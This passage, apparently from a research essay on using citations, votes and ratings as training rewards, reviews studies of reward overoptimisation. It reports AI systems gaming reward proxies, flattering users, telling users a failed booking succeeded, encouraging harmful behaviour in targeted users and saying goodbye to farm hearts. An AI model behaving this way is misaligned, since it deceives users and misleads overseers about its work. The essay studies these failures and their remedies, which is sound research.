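Errors like these are heavy-tailed, with a few vastly larger than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which mentions citation counts as a proxy for being a good scientist, proved that the damage depends on the tails of the error. The correlation between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly among the top-scoring items if the errors follow a bell curve, but can turn negative if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed. The paper estimates that in such cases even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 isn't safe for selecting a group smaller than roughly the top half.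 The damage is worst when the largest errors belong to the worst items. In an example of this from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the goal is lowest when the measure is highest.

The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, may not help. Suppose certain rare outputs score 1,000 points. A model that produces one of them in every thousand answers gains a point on average but otherwise behaves as before, so it incurs almost no penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward this way while being no more useful than the starting model. They looked for such extreme scores in two open reward models and found little sign of them.

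Raw citation counts are heavy-tailed, so using them directly as a reward would be especially risky. Tong and colleagues' win shares and Rasool and colleagues' capped ratings avoid this risk. A cap limits how much reward a model can gain from one spectacular output in a thousand, but it doesn't change which output ranks first, so the figures in the table above would stay the same.

### What experiments found

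Gao and colleagues tested how far developers can optimise answers against a real reward model before the answers stop improving. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as an answer's true value. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and then optimised answers to score well with the new models. The scores from the new models kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of overoptimisation, which means raising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

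For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. Independent bell-curve errors could not have produced the fall, so the reward models must have made errors of another kind.

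A reward based on citation counts has two gaps, one between the predicted count and the real count, and another between the real count and endorsement. This experiment covers only the equivalent of the first. Its labels were always right by the stand-in's standard, so the errors arose only because the new models learned that standard imperfectly. Collecting more citations does not narrow the second gap.

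Later work suggests that even the first gap closes slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, the 15 million forum pairs that Wang and colleagues collected would support only about 11% more improvement than the 720,341 citation pairs. The pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a model with reinforcement learning.

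Changing the training method doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that adjust a language model directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern across several training methods and in best-of-N selection.

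### Which traits spread

Training makes a trait more common if the model's outputs with that trait score higher, on average, than those without it. Shapira and colleagues analysed this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they showed that whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward.

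Training can turn readers' mild preference for a trait into a model that shows it in nearly every answer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have the trait, and the trait adds half a point to the score, enough to win 62% of comparisons with answers that lack it. If training penalizes drift from the original model, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If nothing else affects the score, the share of answers with the trait rises to 23% at β = 0.5, 45% at β = 0.25 and 94% at β = 0.1.

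Applying the same reasoning to the earlier findings about citing and voting yields predictions about trained models. Researchers have observed some of the predicted effects but have not tested others.

Citation rewards are likely to favour fashionable topics and reusable tools over correct but narrow work. A few published examples from Tong and colleagues' judge and idea generator fit this prediction, but nobody has measured whether the generator's topics became more fashionable during training. Comparing its proposals from before and after training would be an easy way to check.

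A model trained on citations should also learn to copy how famous laboratories name and present things, even though it can't acquire their reputation. This is still only a prediction. If many models learned this style, it would no longer indicate anything, but a judge trained on older papers would still reward it.

Training a model to raise these counts is likely to make its writing more provocative wherever criticism adds to the count. The effect is probably small for citations in the natural sciences, larger in moral philosophy, and largest for replies and quoted posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier political posts, which is part of this effect. But people had already written those posts, so the experiment doesn't show how provocative a model would be when writing new ones.

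Training should make minority views rarer in a model's answers. If a tenth of the answers express some view, and expressing it lowers their reward by half a point, training at β = 0.25 reduces that share to about 1.5%. Community Notes raters drifted towards the majority, but the effect is still a prediction for models trained on votes or citations.

Loss of truthfulness is the best-supported of these distortions. Readers slightly penalise words such as "maybe", and surprising findings may attract more citations than sound ones, so a model is likely to learn to sound too certain. Scott and Roberts found that all six models they trained on Reddit scores became less truthful, but their experiment doesn't show which of the voters' habits caused this.

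### Writing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The audience was 20 characters played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, who compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. The more successful of two training methods taught the models to imitate the winning messages and predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the trained models' messages for several kinds of harmful content.

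| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims (sales pitches) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (campaign statements) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric (campaign statements) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media posts) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
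| Encouragement of harmful behaviour (social media posts) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's rate fell after the same training, from about 80 posts to 57, so the average for the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. The experiment shows that training for engagement can increase disinformation, but it gives no reason to expect it usually will.

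El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar details instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims again increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not. Llama's social media posts again became slightly more accurate. The rise in populist rhetoric is the most consistent result and the closest to the predicted spread of provocation. For example, one campaign statement called the candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, but afterwards accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution.

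A simulated audience may like different things from a real one. El and Zou tested only the sales task with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its success with simulated buyers. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to people, but real audiences might punish false claims that the simulated characters could not recognise. For example, a voter may already know a candidate's record, and a social media user may have read the article a post is about.

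In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it learned to deceive and manipulate users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else.

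Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how many real people would. A public forum also makes it harder for a model to target individuals, because everyone sees the same post. But if a model's input identifies the board, the model could still learn to write different things for different communities.

### Thumbs and hearts

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

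The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the user ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

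OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as the ratings. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it, and it did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. A developer who both trains and tests a model on votes could make the same mistake.

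Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are private, so users can't copy earlier ones as forum voters can, and nobody gains public status from a high total. The episode therefore suggests that ratings can reward flattery even without the effects of status, copying and manipulation that distort public counts.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would add a heart to a message from Meta's chatbot, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the researchers hadn't optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

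They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight of the reward for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

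People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye. In the version with the highest weight, it sometimes said it in every message, even to users who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful.

This is the clearest example of a failure of assumption 6. The reward model was an excellent predictor as long as nobody trained the chatbot to score well on it. The correlation it had learned between goodbyes and hearts was real, but existed only because satisfied people were already leaving. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones. The training still achieved its immediate goal, because the chatbot earned more hearts from real people.

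### Optimising less

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the bell-curve model, choosing the best of 10 outputs instead of the best of 100 reduces the gain in other appeal from 4.5 to 2.8 and the gain in endorsement from 1.1 to 0.7. The ratio stays at four to one, so the developer avoids some distortion only by giving up some of the benefit. Stopping early helps more when the danger comes from rare tricks, because the best of 25 outputs can then be much better than the best of 1,000.

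Han and colleagues' results favour the lower weight. It produced about a third of the higher weight's increase in hearts, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. It also avoided the repeated goodbyes, although single goodbyes became more common.

It is hard to know when to stop training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a drift penalty had much the same effect as ending training sooner and didn't improve the best result. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Their rule addresses errors in learning the labels, so a developer who followed it could still overoptimise a count that was a poor guide to endorsement. To detect that, the developer would need a measure of endorsement that wasn't used in training, such as separate agreement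 votes or expert ratings, and would have to stop training when that measure no longer improved.

### Combining signals

Adding other signals can increase the ratio of endorsement to other appeal. Suppose two counts reflect the same endorsement, which has variance 1, and each also reflects other appeal, which has variance 4 and is independent between the counts. Averaging the counts reduces the variance from other appeal to 2, so choosing the item with the highest average out of 100 raises endorsement by 1.4, compared with 1.1 for a single count. Averaging ten such counts would raise it by 2.1.

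Combining counts helps only if they are wrong in different ways. Citations and online attention probably both favour fashionable topics, so averaging them would leave that bias in place. Combining citations with experts' ratings of soundness should work better. Stance labels and approval from people who usually disagree can also help, because each removes one kind of error.

Mixing reward signals also carries a risk, as OpenAI found when its new signals diluted a useful old one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the chatbot for hearts only if its answer is also helpful, instead of adding helpfulness as one term in a sum. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving but not in the middle of a question. They left this for future work.

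*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a different kind of condition, under which training must not make the model agree with the user's stated view more often. Among the models that meet this condition, the developer picks the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The same method could work for any trait that a developer can name and measure, including a famous laboratory's style, but not for one that nobody has noticed.

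### Rewards with visible parts

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward whose parts a developer can read. They had a language model turn the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Their experiments used 89 of these. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights came from AI models' rankings of answers, not from votes.

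For one of the three models tested, the weights rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. A single score would have hidden this problem. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the reward with a penalty and retrained the models. They then asked each model to rate the same text after a user had said they liked or disliked it. The stronger the penalty, the less the user's opinion affected the rating, including for kinds of text left out of the training. Constraining the weights in advance so that no undesirable trait could earn a reward gave similar results.

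Visible criteria can prevent some biases without anyone correcting them by hand. Gaebler and colleagues altered the preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which jobs it recommended to each, so the reward could learn little of the stereotype.

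A developer could fit weights like these to citation or vote data, see how much a fashionable topic or a confident tone contributed, and then set the weights on those criteria to zero. In the bell-curve model, removing three-quarters of the variance in other appeal would raise the gain in endorsement from 1.1 to 1.8. But if the list had no criterion for a laboratory's fame, the fitting process could attribute the effect of fame to a harmless criterion that famous laboratories tend to meet, such as polished writing.

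The method is also untested under hard optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues used each reward to choose answers from a fixed set, then trained the models to imitate the chosen answers. They did not let a model search for new ways to score well, which is how Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye. Gaebler and colleagues warn that any behaviour missing from the list remains outside the developer's control, and that stronger training might exploit it.

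These repairs also give up part of the appeal of public counts, which was that nobody would have to write down a community's values. A developer who decides that sycophancy should never earn a reward, or that a famous name shouldn't count, has to judge which reasons for approval are good, and can't determine that from the counts. The developer could still use the counts to help decide how much weight to give each approved quality.
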